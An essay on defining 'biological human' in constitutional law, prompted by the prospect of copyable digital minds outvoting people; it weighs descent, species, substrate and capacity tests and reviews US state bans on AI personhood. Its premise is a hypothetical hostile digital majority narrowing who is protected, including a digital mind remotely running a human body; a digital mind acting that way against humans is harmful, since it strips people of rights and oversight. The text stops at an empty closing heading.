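# Defining biological humans in law: who would count as protected alongside uploads, hybrids and enhanced people

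## Why a constitution would need to say who is a biological human

Most national constitutions guarantee rights such as life, property and a fair trial to "persons", "everyone" or "human beings", and rarely define these words. A definition would start to matter if people came to share a state with digital minds, which run on computer hardware, whether engineers build them from scratch or copy them from a human brain. If digital minds had political rights and outnumbered people, a constitution might reserve some guarantees for biological humans, so that the new majority could not simply repeal them. Someone would then have to decide who belonged to this protected class, and a hostile majority would have an interest in that decision.

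### How quickly digital minds could outnumber people

The main reason to expect a digital majority is that digital minds can be copied. In *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, Shulman and Bostrom (2020) point out that anyone with spare hardware can copy software exactly, and that more hardware can be built quickly as long as its output covers the cost of making it. Population changes that take humans centuries could then happen within a fraction of one lifetime. Copying also avoids the nine months of pregnancy and the years of childhood, because a copied mind is fully formed from the start.

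Suppose one million digital minds exist and their number doubles every month. There would be about 4.1 billion after twelve months and 8.19 billion, roughly the number of people alive, after thirteen. The human population took 48 years to grow from four to eight billion.

The starting number matters much less than the doubling time. If the number of minds doubled every month, a thousand would pass eight billion after 23 months, ten months later than a million would. If it doubled every year, a million would take thirteen years, still less time than a newborn takes to reach voting age.

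Hardware would limit how fast digital minds could multiply, and nobody knows how much hardware a mind needs. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) estimates that a computer model of a mouse brain takes 15 to 30 kilobytes of memory per neuron. At that rate, the 86 billion neurons of a human brain would fill the memory of roughly 4,500 to 9,000 of the large AI chips of 2025. A million copied people would need billions of chips, so they would probably multiply slowly at first. Minds built from scratch might need far less hardware. Whoever writes the electoral law would also have to decide whether an exact copy is a new person or another instance of the old one, a question Shulman and Bostrom leave open.

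Forecasts of when any of this might begin are uncertain. For *Futures with Digital Minds* (2025), Caviola and Saad surveyed 67 philosophers, AI researchers, forecasters and other specialists in February and March 2025. They asked about computer systems capable of subjective experience, a stricter notion than a mind that runs on hardware. The median estimates were a 20% chance that such a system would exist by 2030, 50% by 2050 and 65% by 2100. Respondents thought the first would most likely come from machine learning rather than a simulated brain.

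Caviola and Saad then asked respondents to assume that the first digital mind was a machine-learning system created by 2040. On that assumption, the median respondent expected digital minds to match the combined welfare capacity of a billion humans within five years. Since the survey considered only minds with at least roughly a human's capacity, this implies about a billion minds at most. That growth is much slower than monthly doubling, but it would still leave very little time to amend a constitution.

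Caviola and Saad warn that their sample probably over-represents people who take digital minds seriously, though a larger survey of AI researchers that they cite also put the even-odds date at 2050. A more important reservation here is that respondents expected public support for full civil rights for digital minds to stay limited in the first decade, so digital minds could outnumber humans without yet making up most voters.

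There is still a case for defining biological humans early. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) argues that work on institutions for the rights of digital beings should start before AI speeds up technological change, because human deliberation will not speed up to match. There is a further reason to define biological humans early, which is that digital minds would help write any definition adopted after they can vote.

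### What "person" means in constitutions today

In law, a natural person is an individual human being, considered as a holder of rights. A legal person is anything the law treats as able to hold rights and duties, including companies and, since 2017, the Whanganui River in New Zealand. A legislature can create legal persons by ordinary statute, so it could make digital minds legal persons, though some US states have already passed laws against this.

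The word "person" alone is a weak way to limit protection to humans. The Fourteenth Amendment to the US Constitution forbids the states to deny "any person" the equal protection of the laws, and the Supreme Court has applied it to companies since the 1880s. "Natural person" would exclude companies, but it means a human being, and the law does not say what a human being is. Germany's Basic Law opens by declaring human dignity inviolable but never defines who is human. Civil codes commonly state when a human being acquires legal capacity, usually at birth, but assume it is clear which beings are human.

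That worked because every candidate was either born to a human mother or plainly not human. The bitter disputes about personhood were over which humans had rights, and from when. American slavery denied enslaved people nearly every right, but the Constitution still called them "other Persons" in the clause that counted them at three fifths when dividing seats in Congress. People on different sides of the abortion debate disagree over when a human life begins to hold rights, but nobody argues that the embryo belongs to another species.

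Constitutions usually guard against a hostile majority through entrenchment, which makes a provision harder to amend than ordinary law, or impossible to amend. An amendment to the US Constitution normally needs two thirds of both houses of Congress and then three quarters of the states. Germany's Basic Law forbids any amendment that affects the principle of human dignity. But entrenchment protects only the wording, so if the wording does not define "human", a court, or a statute that the court accepts, can change who is protected without an amendment.

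So the definition would have to go into the constitution too, and it could leave out people who need the protection or let in those it was meant to guard against. Avoiding one error tends to make the other more likely. Requiring a body free of machine parts would exclude everyone with a brain implant as well as digital minds. If the definition instead covered anyone with a human past, it would admit uploads (digital minds made by scanning a particular person's brain and running a model of it), possibly by the billion. A person wrongly left out would lose the guarantees at once, whereas newcomers wrongly let in may do no harm until there are enough of them to control whatever powers the class holds.

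### Seven test cases

Seven cases, some real and some imagined, show where a definition comes under strain.

1. The edited child is born to human parents after someone altered its genome at the embryo stage. It can pass the alteration on to children of its own.
2. The implant user has electrodes in or on the brain that read its signals, send signals into it, or both. The rest of the brain is ordinary living tissue.
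3. The gradually replaced brain belongs to a person whose neurons give way, a few at a time, to artificial parts that do the same job. No single operation marks the point at which the person stopped being biological.
4. The upload has the memories and character of the person whose brain was the model for it. It contains no living tissue, and anyone with the hardware can copy it.
5. The re-embodied upload has gone back into flesh: a laboratory grows a human body and writes the upload's memories and character into its living brain. A doctor examining this body would find nothing but human cells.
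6. The remotely run body is a living human body whose speech and movements a digital mind directs, through an implant, from a computer somewhere else. It would pass any DNA test, and it could walk into a polling station.
7. The human-animal chimera is an animal with human cells in its brain. Its parents are animals, but part of whatever goes on in its head depends on human neurons.

Several of these are hybrids, beings that combine living human tissue with machine parts or with tissue of another species. An enhanced person is someone of human birth whose body, brain or genome has been altered beyond restoring health. Whether the edited child is one depends on what the edit was for.

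The upload is the most awkward of the seven because both errors can apply to it. It may be the continuation of someone who was recently in the protected class, and it is also a mind that can multiply without limit.

### How far the technology has come

Gene-edited children, implant users and animals with human brain cells already exist. The other four cases, including human uploading, are still hypothetical.

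In November 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose embryos he had edited to try to disable a gene that HIV uses to enter cells. A third child was born in 2019, and a Chinese court sentenced He to three years in prison that same year. No other birth from an edited embryo had become public through 2025. Doctors also edit patients' genes after birth, as a Philadelphia hospital did in 2025 for an infant with a rare metabolic disorder. That treatment targeted the liver, so the patient's future children should not inherit the change.

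Brain implants have spread further. Many thousands of people, most of them with Parkinson's disease or similar disorders, have deep brain stimulators, which send electrical pulses into the brain. Implanted brain-computer interfaces, which read brain signals so that a computer can act on them, are much rarer. Hong Bo, chief scientist of the Lingang Laboratory, counted about 120 people in China who had carried one for more than a month as of November 2026, according to 科技区角's *中国脑机接口植入患者人数已达120人* (2026), an article on a Chinese technology trade site. The article also lists 21 participants for the American company Neuralink in January 2026 and ten for its competitor Synchron in November 2025. The three figures add up to about 150, though they come from different dates and leave out other firms. In March 2026 China's regulator approved the first invasive brain-computer interface to reach the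 market anywhere. It drives an air-powered glove that helps people paralysed by a neck injury grasp things.

*Clinical safety assessment of implanted brain-computer interfaces* (Tu, 2026) reports that these interfaces are beginning to move from short laboratory sessions to long-term home use, but that the patient groups are still too small, and overlap too much, for good comparisons of safety. Neuralink's *Clinical Trials* lists active trials of computer or robotic arm control and of decoding words from thought, all for people with paralysis or severe speech impairment. The users of these devices are hybrids, but they are not enhanced persons, because the devices stand in for a lost ability. People with cochlear implants, which stimulate the hearing nerve, are also hybrids and are far more numerous. Surgeons have fitted more than a million of these implants. A definition of biological humans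 that excluded anyone with electronics in the nervous system would immediately remove a large number of people from the category.

A remotely run body would need an implant that writes to the brain in great detail, and present devices write only crudely. The company Cortec reported in 2026 that one implant had both stimulated a stroke patient's brain as therapy and let the patient control a computer. Its chief executive says in Alexander's *Brain-computer interfaces are here but long road ahead* that this was, to the company's knowledge, a first. Only animals have had their bodies directed from outside. In 2002 researchers in New York steered rats through obstacle courses with electrodes that imitated a touch on the whiskers and rewarded correct turns.

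In two trials published in 2025, surgeons placed living neurons grown from stem cells in the brains of 19 people with Parkinson's disease, but nobody has replaced a person's neurons with artificial ones. A Stanford University group reported in 2022 that clusters of human brain cells transplanted into newborn rats had connected to the rats' brains and responded when the researchers moved the rats' whiskers.

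As for uploads, the largest complete wiring map of any brain is of a male fruit fly and dates from September 2026. It covers just over 166,000 neurons, including those of the nerve cord. A human brain has about half a million times as many. Januszewski and Jain, who worked on the fly map at Google, write in *A connectomics milestone* (2026) that modelling a human brain "remains out of reach". The largest piece of human brain mapped in similar detail by 2025 was a cubic millimetre, less than a millionth of the whole. Zanichelli and colleagues report that experts had fully checked 104 of its roughly 16,000 cells.

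A map of a brain's connections is not yet a working brain. Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026) describes a model of about 140,000 fly neurons connected to a simulated body, which walks towards food, stops to clean its antennae and eats. The company acknowledges that only a handful of signals pass from the brain model to the body, that separately trained software moves the legs, and that learning, hormones and inner states such as hunger are largely missing. After the new fly map prompted a wave of similar demonstrations, Mineault's *Are flies playing Beat Saber?* (2026) stated flatly that nobody has uploaded a fly. The map records how many connections run between two neurons, but not the exact strength and delay of each connection or the electrical properties of each cell.

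Zanichelli and colleagues would call a model an emulation only if it produces a brain's outputs through the same internal causes. A model that merely matches the outputs is a simulation. Their example of a simulation is a language model trained on somebody's diary. It could imitate the writer's style, but if someone asked about a childhood memory that the diary never mentions, it would most likely make one up. Any law that gave uploads a status would have to distinguish emulations from simulations, and convincing imitations of people are much easier to make than emulations.

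Mapping a brain at this level of detail also destroys it. Technicians preserve the tissue chemically after death, cut it into slices tens of nanometres thick and photograph each slice. Unless the method changes, the first upload to claim a place in a protected class will do so as the continuation of someone who has died.

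## Tests of origin: descent and species

The simplest way to define biological humans is by their origin. Hardly anybody disputes who is human today, so a constitution could start with the people now alive and add their descendants. Or it could protect members of the species *Homo sapiens*. On most biologists' understanding of a species, the second approach is a version of the first, though it sounds more scientific.

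### The descent test

The descent test includes those born of, or derived from, people already included. Written out, it has three clauses:

1. Every human being alive on a fixed date belongs to the protected class.
2. Anyone who derives from a member also belongs.
3. Nobody else belongs.

The rule is recursive because its second clause applies to its own results, admitting the members' children, then their grandchildren, and so on without end. The class is the smallest set that contains everyone alive on the date and everyone who derives from someone in the set. The third clause makes it the smallest, because without that clause a legislature could add any group and still comply with the other two.

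Existing law already comes close to this test. In *Biotechnologies nibbling at the legal "human"* (2019), Knoppers and Greely, law professors at McGill and Stanford, write that the law starts by treating any living organism born from a person as a natural person, at least from birth until death. The test here traces descent forwards from a date, unlike the laws of Nazi Germany, which traced it backwards by counting grandparents.

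The first clause can leave "human being" undefined as long as no doubtful candidate exists yet, so the date should fall before the first upload. Fertility clinics store embryos and sperm for decades, so a child could be born from a frozen embryo after the date even though both genetic parents died before it. That child would derive from nobody in the class. Counting everyone who died in the hundred years before the date as a member would solve this.

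Because the test depends only on origin, no later change to a member's body can end their membership. The edited child and the implant user remain members, as does the person whose brain is gradually replaced by artificial parts, even after the last living neuron is gone. This strongly protects members against a hostile majority, which could not strip anyone of status by examining them. The remotely run body is also a member because its parents were human, even though a digital mind speaks through it.

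Under a recursive rule, however, a mistake about one person also affects their descendants. If officials wrongly remove one woman, her children may lose the membership they had through her, and so may their own children. How far the error spreads depends on whether a child needs one member parent or two. A mistaken admission spreads as well, and much faster if the newcomer can be copied. If a court admitted a single upload, every copy would be a member too, because it derives from a member. If the copies doubled every month, they would outnumber people in less than three years.

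### What counts as derivation

Much therefore depends on what "derives from" means. If it means growing from a member's egg or sperm, the definition covers nearly everyone born so far, including children born through IVF and surrogacy. It might not cover a clone, whose nuclear DNA comes from one person's body cell, or a child whose genome a machine assembled from a computer file. Researchers in Japan have bred mice from eggs grown from reprogrammed body cells. A drafter would have to decide whether a human egg made this way counts as a member's egg.

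Birth from a member's body is easier to prove, because births usually have witnesses. But a test based on birth alone would exclude any child who grew in an artificial womb and include any embryo a member agreed to carry.

A clause broad enough to cover clones can easily cover mere human cells too. HeLa cells, which laboratories have grown since 1951 from the tumour of an American patient, Henrietta Lacks, derive from a human being, and so do the human neurons in the chimera's brain. As Knoppers and Greely point out, a human lymphocyte (a kind of white blood cell) is not a legal person. The clause has to require a whole organism and specify whether an animal with some human cells is an organism that derives from a person.

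Drafters sometimes try to cover future techniques with a general phrase, which is risky. In 2011 Mississippi voters rejected an amendment to their state constitution that would have defined "person" as "every human being from the moment of fertilization, cloning, or the equivalent thereof". Parasidis (2012), in *Defining the Essence of Being Human*, objects that this begged the question, since the amendment did not explain which beings are human. It gave no guidance on human-animal chimeras, for instance. The words "or the equivalent thereof" might also have covered uploads, since a court could have decided that copying a person's brain by scanning it was close enough to cloning.

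An upload could argue for membership in two ways. First, it could say that it derives from the person whose brain it was modelled on, and more fully than any child derives from a parent. A child gets about half its DNA from each parent but none of their memories, while an upload gets all of the person's memories. Limiting derivation to eggs, sperm and cloned cells would defeat that argument. Second, the upload could say that it *is* the original person. If so, it was alive on the fixed date and qualifies under the first clause without having to derive from anyone.

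Philosophers have never agreed on what makes someone the same person over time, and a constitution is a poor place to settle the question. A drafter could avoid it by attaching status to a living body, so that the status ends when the body dies. Because scanning a brain in enough detail currently requires a dead brain, an upload would not qualify. If technicians learned to scan a brain without destroying it, the original person would keep the status, and the upload would need a separate claim.

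Under this solution, a hostile court could still decide that the person with the gradually replaced brain had died during the replacement. The solution would also fail to exclude the re-embodied upload, whose new body grew from human cells. If the clause admits clones, that body derives from a member by a biological route, whatever memories its brain contains.

### The species test

The species test includes the members of *Homo sapiens*. Biologists have not agreed on what a species is, so science alone may not settle who qualifies. Carl Linnaeus, who named our species in 1758, listed identifying features for other animals, but for humans he wrote "know thyself" instead. Biologists have since proposed more than twenty definitions of a species, and they disagree about whether breeding, ancestry or genetic similarity matters most.

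The most familiar definition of a species, given by the biologist Ernst Mayr in 1942, is a group of populations that can breed with each other in nature but not with outsiders. It applies to populations, so a person who cannot have children is still human because of the population they were born into. Other biologists define a species as a lineage, a single branch of the tree of life between one split and the next. The philosopher David Hull argued in *A Matter of Individuality* (1978) that, on this view, an animal exactly like an extinct pterodactyl but with a separate origin would belong to a new species. By the same reasoning, a body built molecule by molecule to match a human one would not be *Homo sapiens*.

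If breeding or lineage defines the species, an individual belongs to it because of its parents. The species test then works much like a descent test that starts about 300,000 years ago, the age of the oldest known fossils usually assigned to *Homo sapiens*. It leaves open the same questions about clones and laboratory-grown bodies.

The species definitions can also give different answers about the same population. Neanderthals had been a separate lineage for roughly half a million years when they met modern humans, yet the two groups had children together, and most people outside Africa still carry a little Neanderthal DNA. Taxonomists still disagree about whether Neanderthals were a separate species, but the dispute is harmless because there are no living Neanderthals whose rights depend on it.

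A test of genetic similarity would not depend on ancestry, and a laboratory could run it on a drop of blood. A 1997 UNESCO declaration describes the human genome as underlying the unity of the human family. Knoppers and Greely object that there is no single human genome to compare anybody with. Each person has their own, and genomes change with every generation. Human genomes also overlap heavily with those of other animals and include DNA from two extinct groups, the Neanderthals and the Denisovans.

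Geneticists use reference sequences to compare genomes, not to decide who belongs to the species. The first complete one, published in 2022, came from a hydatidiform mole, a growth that forms in a failed pregnancy, so it is not the genome of anyone who was ever born. A reference from 2023 combines the genomes of 47 people.

There is also no obvious place to draw a line. Two people differ on average at about one DNA letter in a thousand, while a person and a chimpanzee differ at about twelve in a thousand in the stretches that can be matched. A legislature could put the boundary anywhere between these figures, and a hostile one could put it close enough to the human average to exclude people with unusual ancestry or many genetic edits.

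### When an edited lineage can no longer interbreed

A single edit would not take anyone out of the species under any of these definitions. Every child is born with several dozen mutations that neither parent had. About one in a hundred people of northern European ancestry already lack a working copy of the gene that He Jiankui tried to disable. Difficulty would arise if edits accumulated until people in an edited lineage could no longer have children with other people.

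A group of people could become largely unable to have children with others without looking or thinking very differently. Most people have 46 chromosomes, but about one in a thousand has 45 because two have fused. These people are usually healthy, though they have a higher risk of miscarriage. Wang and colleagues, in *Potential Speciation in Humans Involving Robertsonian Translocations* (2013), described a healthy man with 44, whose children with most partners would have 45. If one partner had several such fusions and the other had none, the couple could be largely infertile.

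Geneticists could also create a barrier to interbreeding on purpose. Maselko and colleagues, in *Engineering multiple species-like genetic incompatibilities in insects* (2020), gave fruit flies a genetic switch that killed the offspring they had with wild flies. The engineered flies could still breed with each other.

If something similar happened in people, there would be two species by Mayr's definition, but the definition wouldn't determine which was *Homo sapiens*. Under zoology's naming rules, a name stays with the species that contains its type specimen. The botanist William Stearn designated Linnaeus as the human type in 1959, so unedited people would probably keep the name even if they had become a small minority. Some biologists who define species as lineages think a species ends whenever it splits, and on that view neither group would still be *Homo sapiens*.

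The lineages might not divide into two separate species. An edited lineage might be unable to breed with unedited people, while a partly edited lineage could breed with both. In all these cases, people could lose their place in a legal class defined as *Homo sapiens* because taxonomists had revised a classification, without any vote or amendment.

In *Protecting the Endangered Human* (2002), the lawyers George Annas, Lori Andrews and Rosario Isasi proposed a treaty banning reproductive cloning and inheritable genetic alteration. They argued that inheritable changes could produce a new species or subspecies whose members might see ordinary people as inferior and enslave or slaughter them. Ordinary people might also kill the newcomers first, out of fear. They thought that human rights rest on a nature all humans share, so only a body representing the whole world could rightly decide to change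 it.

Their fear does not depend on taxonomy, since people have often enslaved and killed members of their own species. But a species test would make matters worse, because a court that classed an edited lineage as a separate species would also remove its legal protections. A ban would also leave unsettled the legal status of any children born despite it.

### Species and machines in American state laws

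AI Frontiers' *It's Too Early to Ban AI Personhood*, a commentary from 1 September 2026, counts 12 US states with bills since 2022 to rule out legal personhood for AI. Four states' bills became law: Idaho's in 2022, North Dakota's in 2023, Utah's in 2024 and Tennessee's in 2026. Bills in the other eight states, including Missouri, Ohio and Wisconsin, had not become law. Later that month, a Kentucky legislator announced another bill.

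The chapter *Legal Personhood* (2024) in the Utah Code uses a species test, defining a human being as "a member of the species classified as Homo sapiens". It bars courts, the legislature and other public bodies that make rules or decide cases from granting or recognising legal personhood for artificial intelligence, inanimate objects, bodies of water, land, real property, atmospheric gases, astronomical objects, weather, plants, nonhuman animals and "any other member of a taxonomic domain that is not a human being".

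A domain is the highest rank in biological classification. The usual three are bacteria, archaea and eukaryotes, the last of which includes all animals, plants and fungi. The final item on the list covers mushrooms and microbes but not an upload, which is not an organism and so belongs to no domain. To exclude an upload, a court would have to find that it was an inanimate object or artificial intelligence, which the chapter does not define. Most judges would probably do so, but an upload's lawyer could reply that nobody designed this intelligence, which technicians had copied from a natural one.

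The more worrying case is a person whose brain has been gradually replaced. This person was born a member of *Homo sapiens*, but a court might also describe the mind that now runs on artificial parts as artificial intelligence, and the ban on AI personhood contains no exception for human beings. A sympathetic judge could rely on the words "any other member", which suggest that the legislature assumed everything on the list was nonhuman, but a hostile judge could ignore them. The word "classified" is also vague, because the chapter does not specify who does the classifying.

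The Nonhuman Rights Project, which litigates for animals, asked a Utah court to declare the law unconstitutional in its *Complaint for Declaratory Relief* (2025). The group argues that the law bars legal rights for anything outside *Homo sapiens* and leaves companies' legal status in doubt. Companies probably keep their personhood, because they are not on the list and the chapter's definition of legal personhood covers persons "other than an individual". But the complaint quotes a press report in which the bill's sponsor, Walt Brooks, would not say whether companies should keep it. Brooks described the intent as "to define personhood as a human being".

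The complaint also argues that the ban makes Utah's pet trusts, which let people leave money for a pet, unenforceable because a beneficiary has to be a legal person. One passage describes the boundary as the genus *Homo* instead of the species, which would include Neanderthals. A court applying the law could also confuse the two.

Tennessee came close to adopting a species test as well. The Tennessee General Assembly's *House Bill 849*, which had an identical Senate companion, defined four terms as introduced:

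- "Person" included companies but excluded artificial intelligence, algorithms, software, computer hardware and "any type of machine".
- "Human being" meant an individual living member of *Homo sapiens*, including the unborn from fertilisation onwards.
- "Natural person" meant an individual living member of *Homo sapiens*, with the same exclusions for AI and machines but no mention of the unborn.
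- "Life" meant the condition that distinguishes animals from inorganic matter, again with the exclusions.

An embryo would clearly have been a human being under this text, but only arguably a natural person. The definition of life left out plants, although an earlier Tennessee bill, LegiScan's *TN HB2817*, from the 2023-2024 session, had included them. An upload would have been excluded because it is software. Like Utah's law, the bill did not say what happens when a member of *Homo sapiens* is also arguably a machine, as someone with a largely artificial brain might be.

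The Senate removed nearly all of this on 6 April 2026, according to the summary in Legilist's *SB 837* (2025). The rewritten bill only excluded AI, algorithms, software, hardware and machines from the word "person". The caption of the enacted version in FastDemocracy's *HB 849* (2025) matches this, and the bill became Public Chapter 781 that month. A tracker from the law firm Orrick still lists all four terms, which seems to reflect the earlier wording. The Tennessee act therefore has no species test, but it still excludes software from "person", so an upload is no better off than under the original bill.

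According to AI Frontiers, supporters of the early bills mainly opposed rights for nature and animals, and AI was almost an afterthought. Debele, in *Utah Advances Anti-Rights of Nature Bill with Implications for Artificial Intelligence*, places Utah's bill in the same movement, and Brooks cited a lawsuit that sought the release of Happy, an elephant in a New York zoo. The sponsors' reported motives have little to do with uploads or digital majorities.

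Later sponsors were responding to AI itself. Senator Mark Pody wanted to distinguish man-made systems from "God-created life", according to the Tennessee House GOP's *Bill Responds to AI Chatbots on ballots, robot CEOs, and tragic deaths* (2026). The same press release mentions AI candidates for office, AI chief executives and suicides among people attached to chatbots. Representative Michele Reneau, the House sponsor, argues in Elect Michele's *machines are tools people are persons* that courts would otherwise decide whether AI systems qualify as persons. The Ohio sponsor has also given religious reasons. James (2026) reports in *Proposed Kentucky law would ensure AI isn't considered a 'person'* that the Kentucky proposal is meant to stop people from using AI to shield themselves from criminal liability.

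A 2010 Nebraska abortion law also defined "human" as a member of *Homo sapiens*. Parasidis criticises both this law and the Mississippi proposal for presenting moral judgments as medical facts.

All four personhood laws restrict who else can have rights and guarantee nothing to humans, so they offer only limited help to someone drafting a protected class. A definition that decides who keeps the right to life or property needs to be more precise about people than one that only excludes machines.

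### "Substantially" human

Knoppers and Greely think the law can manage without an exact definition of "human" and propose that a being need only be "substantially" human. They note that people typically have two arms and two legs, but nobody doubts the humanity of someone who has lost a limb or wears an artificial one. Rare genetic variations, animal tissue and mechanical implants would likewise count in the decision without disqualifying anyone. By their test, a mouse with a human immune system is not substantially human.

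They decline to set a percentage. Courts would have to judge what counts as "substantially", as they already do with "unreasonable" and "best interests". Such words guide decisions without giving exact answers, much as a jury needs stronger proof under "beyond a reasonable doubt" than under "preponderance of the evidence". In most cases courts could adopt the standard without new legislation. Their deeper reason for not setting a percentage is that living things blend into one another, so any sharp boundary would be artificial.

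On this view, whether tissue counts as human would also depend on its history. There is a good case for counting a kidney that grew inside a person as human, even if its genome is odd, but perhaps not one grown entirely in a laboratory. A pig's kidney might become human tissue after working in a patient for years.

The standard gives sensible results for existing cases. The edited child and the implant user are substantially human, and a rat with some human neurons is not. An upload has no human body or genome, so it would presumably fail, although a judge who thought memory and character were the substance of a person might disagree. Gradual brain replacement is a harder case, because the body is still human but the most important organ is not. Knoppers and Greely observe that the law counts babies born with most of the brain missing as human, which suggests that a being could lack a normal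 human brain and still qualify.

The main objection to the "substantially human" test is that the outcome depends on who is judging. Knoppers and Greely accept that results may vary "from judge to judge and culture to culture". That may be tolerable while every judge is human and has nothing to gain from narrowing the protected class. Under a digital majority, the judges might be digital minds or owe their appointments to them. They could find, case by case, that people with a certain implant or a certain number of edits were no longer substantially human, and the wording would allow it. Thousands of earlier decisions limit how a judge can interpret a word like "reckless", but few would exist for "substantially human".

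Courts also have to interpret more exact wording. Utah's law, for example, does not define "artificial intelligence". But under the descent test, a court usually has to decide who somebody's parents were, which leaves less room for discretion than deciding how human somebody is. The looser standard would be much safer if courts could use it only to include people whom the descent test missed, such as a child with a machine-assembled genome, and never to exclude anyone who passed that test.

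## Tests of present makeup: substrate and capacity

A definition could be based on what someone is now rather than where they came from. A substrate test includes those whose minds run on living human tissue, and a capacity test includes those with given abilities, such as consciousness or reason. Either test could settle the status of an abandoned child whose parents are unknown. But bodies and abilities change, so someone who passes at thirty could fail by eighty.

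### Four ways to measure a substrate

A substrate test has to allow for implants, so it must specify how much living tissue is enough. Lawyers who write about human-animal chimeras have already suggested such tests. *Endowed by Their Creator?* (Boyle, 2011) cites one that would require higher mental abilities and a "significant percentage" of human tissue. A legislature would have to turn "significant" into a number and decide what to count.

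The simplest method is to measure what share of a person's weight is living tissue. The brain makes up only about 2% of an adult's weight, so a person with an entirely artificial brain would still be about 98% living tissue, a higher share than someone with two artificial legs would have.

A count of neurons is more closely related to the mind, but neurons are spread unevenly. About 69 billion of the brain's 86 billion are in the cerebellum, which mainly coordinates movement. Only about 16 billion are in the cerebral cortex, on which most reasoning and language depend. If the law required at least half of a person's neurons to be living, someone with an artificial cortex would pass and someone with an artificial cerebellum would fail. Yet in 2014 doctors in China described a 24-year-old woman who had been born without a cerebellum and could walk and talk.

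The two measures also give different results for chimeras. Boyle describes a Stanford researcher's plan for mice whose brain cells would all be human. Such a mouse would be about 2% human by weight but 100% human by neuron count. The researcher intended to kill any mouse whose brain developed a human structure, which suggests he thought the organisation of the cells mattered more than their number.

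A third option is to measure the share of mental function that living tissue performs. Mental function has no unit, so an examiner might switch off the machine parts and see what the person could no longer do. This test would count most heavily against people who depend most on their devices. A paralysed patient whose speech implant was switched off might be almost unable to communicate, even though living neurons produced the thoughts behind the words.

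Finally, a legal test could depend on whether the brain or the device controls behaviour. When an implant moves a cursor, the brain decides and the device carries out the decision. Control is less clear with some deep brain stimulators, which adjust their own pulses in response to the brain's signals. American regulators approved one such stimulator for Parkinson's disease in 2025.

Today's implant users would easily pass a test of how biological they are if it went by body weight or neuron count. If it went by mental function, someone whose implant connected them to a computer that did most of their reasoning could fail, even with all their neurons intact.

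The remotely run body would pass the weight and neuron tests but fail the control test. That result could be wrong even though a digital mind is speaking, because the body's own brain might still be conscious but unable to act. The control test would then strip a victim of protection because somebody had taken over their body, and a hostile majority could remove people from the protected class by hijacking them. It would be safer to keep the person in the class and refuse to treat anything the digital mind did through the body, such as voting, as that person's act.

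### A brain replaced over a hundred years

Suppose surgeons replace 1% of a woman's original neurons each year, about 860 million, with artificial parts that do the same job, and the law protects only people who still have more than half of their original neurons. After 49 years she has 51%. In year 50, the replacement of a single neuron brings her down to exactly half, and she loses the law's protection, including her right to life, though she talks and acts just as she did before.

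Nobody could identify the neuron whose replacement would take a person past the halfway line. The figure of 86 billion neurons in a human brain is an average from four brains, which researchers had to dissolve to count the cells, and individuals vary by many billions. If surgeons replaced exactly 860 million neurons a year, someone who started with 78 billion would cross the line about nine years before someone who started with 94 billion.

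Counting *original* neurons is also a mistake, because a severe stroke can kill more than a billion of them, which would bring the patient closer to losing protection. If the law instead compared living neurons with artificial ones, a later majority could still change the threshold. Raising it from a half to nine tenths would end protection for everyone who had reached the tenth year of replacement.

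The philosopher Derek Parfit used a similar series of cases to ask when a person stops existing. His *A Response* (1987) describes the Physical Spectrum, in which some proportion of the cells in his brain and body, from none to all, is replaced with exact duplicates. The resulting person is always just like him. If only 1% of the cells are new, the person is clearly Parfit. If all of them are, most people would think Parfit had died and a replica had taken his place. But it is hard to know what to think when the proportion is a half or nine tenths.

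Parfit calls this "an empty question". Once we know which cells were replaced, we know everything, and "Parfit survived" and "Parfit was replaced by a replica" describe the same events. He compares it to a club that stops meeting and starts again years later with the same name and rules. Nobody thinks there must be a hidden fact about whether it is the same club. Parfit admits this is much harder to believe about one's own future, since most of us feel that a person in pain tomorrow must either be us or not be us.

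Another series changes the mind as well as the body. *Parfit's combined spectrum*, a set of Pomona College class notes, explains that the person at the far end is plainly somebody else (Greta Garbo, in Parfit's version). So a question can have clear and opposite answers at the two ends of a series and no answer in the middle.

Parfit's replacement cells are living duplicates, so everyone on his Physical Spectrum would pass a substrate test, including the replica. But his reasoning applies to artificial neurons too. If he is right, there is no fact about what percentage of artificial neurons stops a person from being a biological human, so a legislature would have to choose one without an expert witness to discover it. If a hostile majority chose a different percentage, no one could prove that choice wrong.

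Chalmers (2014), in *Mind Uploading*, argues that the person's consciousness would survive the whole process. He assumes that each artificial part reproduces the behaviour of the part it replaces, which may turn out to be impossible. If it is possible, there are three options:

1. Consciousness disappears suddenly. Then there must be some tiny part, perhaps one neuron, whose replacement turns a fully conscious person into an unconscious one. Chalmers finds this extremely unlikely.
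2. Consciousness fades gradually. Then people partway through would have lost much of their experience, perhaps seeing only in black and white, while sincerely reporting that nothing had changed. Chalmers thinks it implausible that anyone could be so badly wrong about their own mind.
3. Consciousness stays. Chalmers considers this by far the most plausible.

Someone who thinks consciousness needs living tissue can accept the second option, though it is strange. But the fifty per cent line is a poor test whether or not Chalmers is right. If he is right, it separates people whose experience is the same. If he is wrong, consciousness might have faded long before or after the line, and nobody could tell. Chalmers also expects that people would find it very hard to believe that their partly replaced friends and relatives were no longer conscious, so voters might well regard the line as unjust.

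Chalmers makes a parallel argument about identity. If artificial parts replace 1% of Dave's brain each month for a hundred months, and no single step ends Dave's existence, then the wholly artificial Dave at the end is still Dave. Chalmers acknowledges the reply that many small steps can add up to a big change and that survival may come in degrees. But he notes that the matter in our brains is replaced over the years, and we don't usually think this slowly kills us.

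If Dave survives a replacement that takes years, it is hard to see why he wouldn't survive one that takes hours or seconds. The extreme case is replacing the whole brain at once, which is hardly different from destroying it and running an upload. So a court that kept Dave in the class because his mind had continued would find it hard to refuse an upload. *A Computational Systems Framework for AI-Mediated Identity and Human Continuity* (Tirkey, 2026) proposes that the law should govern a person's identity across biological and technological forms while keeping human personhood distinct from AI. Under that proposal, an upload could argue that it counts as a human person rather than an AI.

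Chalmers is unsure whether instant uploading is survival. In a 2009 survey he cites, 38% of philosophers leaned towards counting teletransportation (destroying a body and building a duplicate elsewhere) as survival, and 31% as death. When a 2020 survey asked about uploading, more than half chose death and about a quarter chose survival. Attaching status to the living body, as a descent test can, would cover Dave but not uploads.

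Even this leaves a gap. Chalmers points out that the artificial parts could run on a distant computer and communicate with the nerves by radio. At the end of this process, Dave would be physically indistinguishable from a remotely run body, although the mind in control would be his own.

### Arbitrary lines

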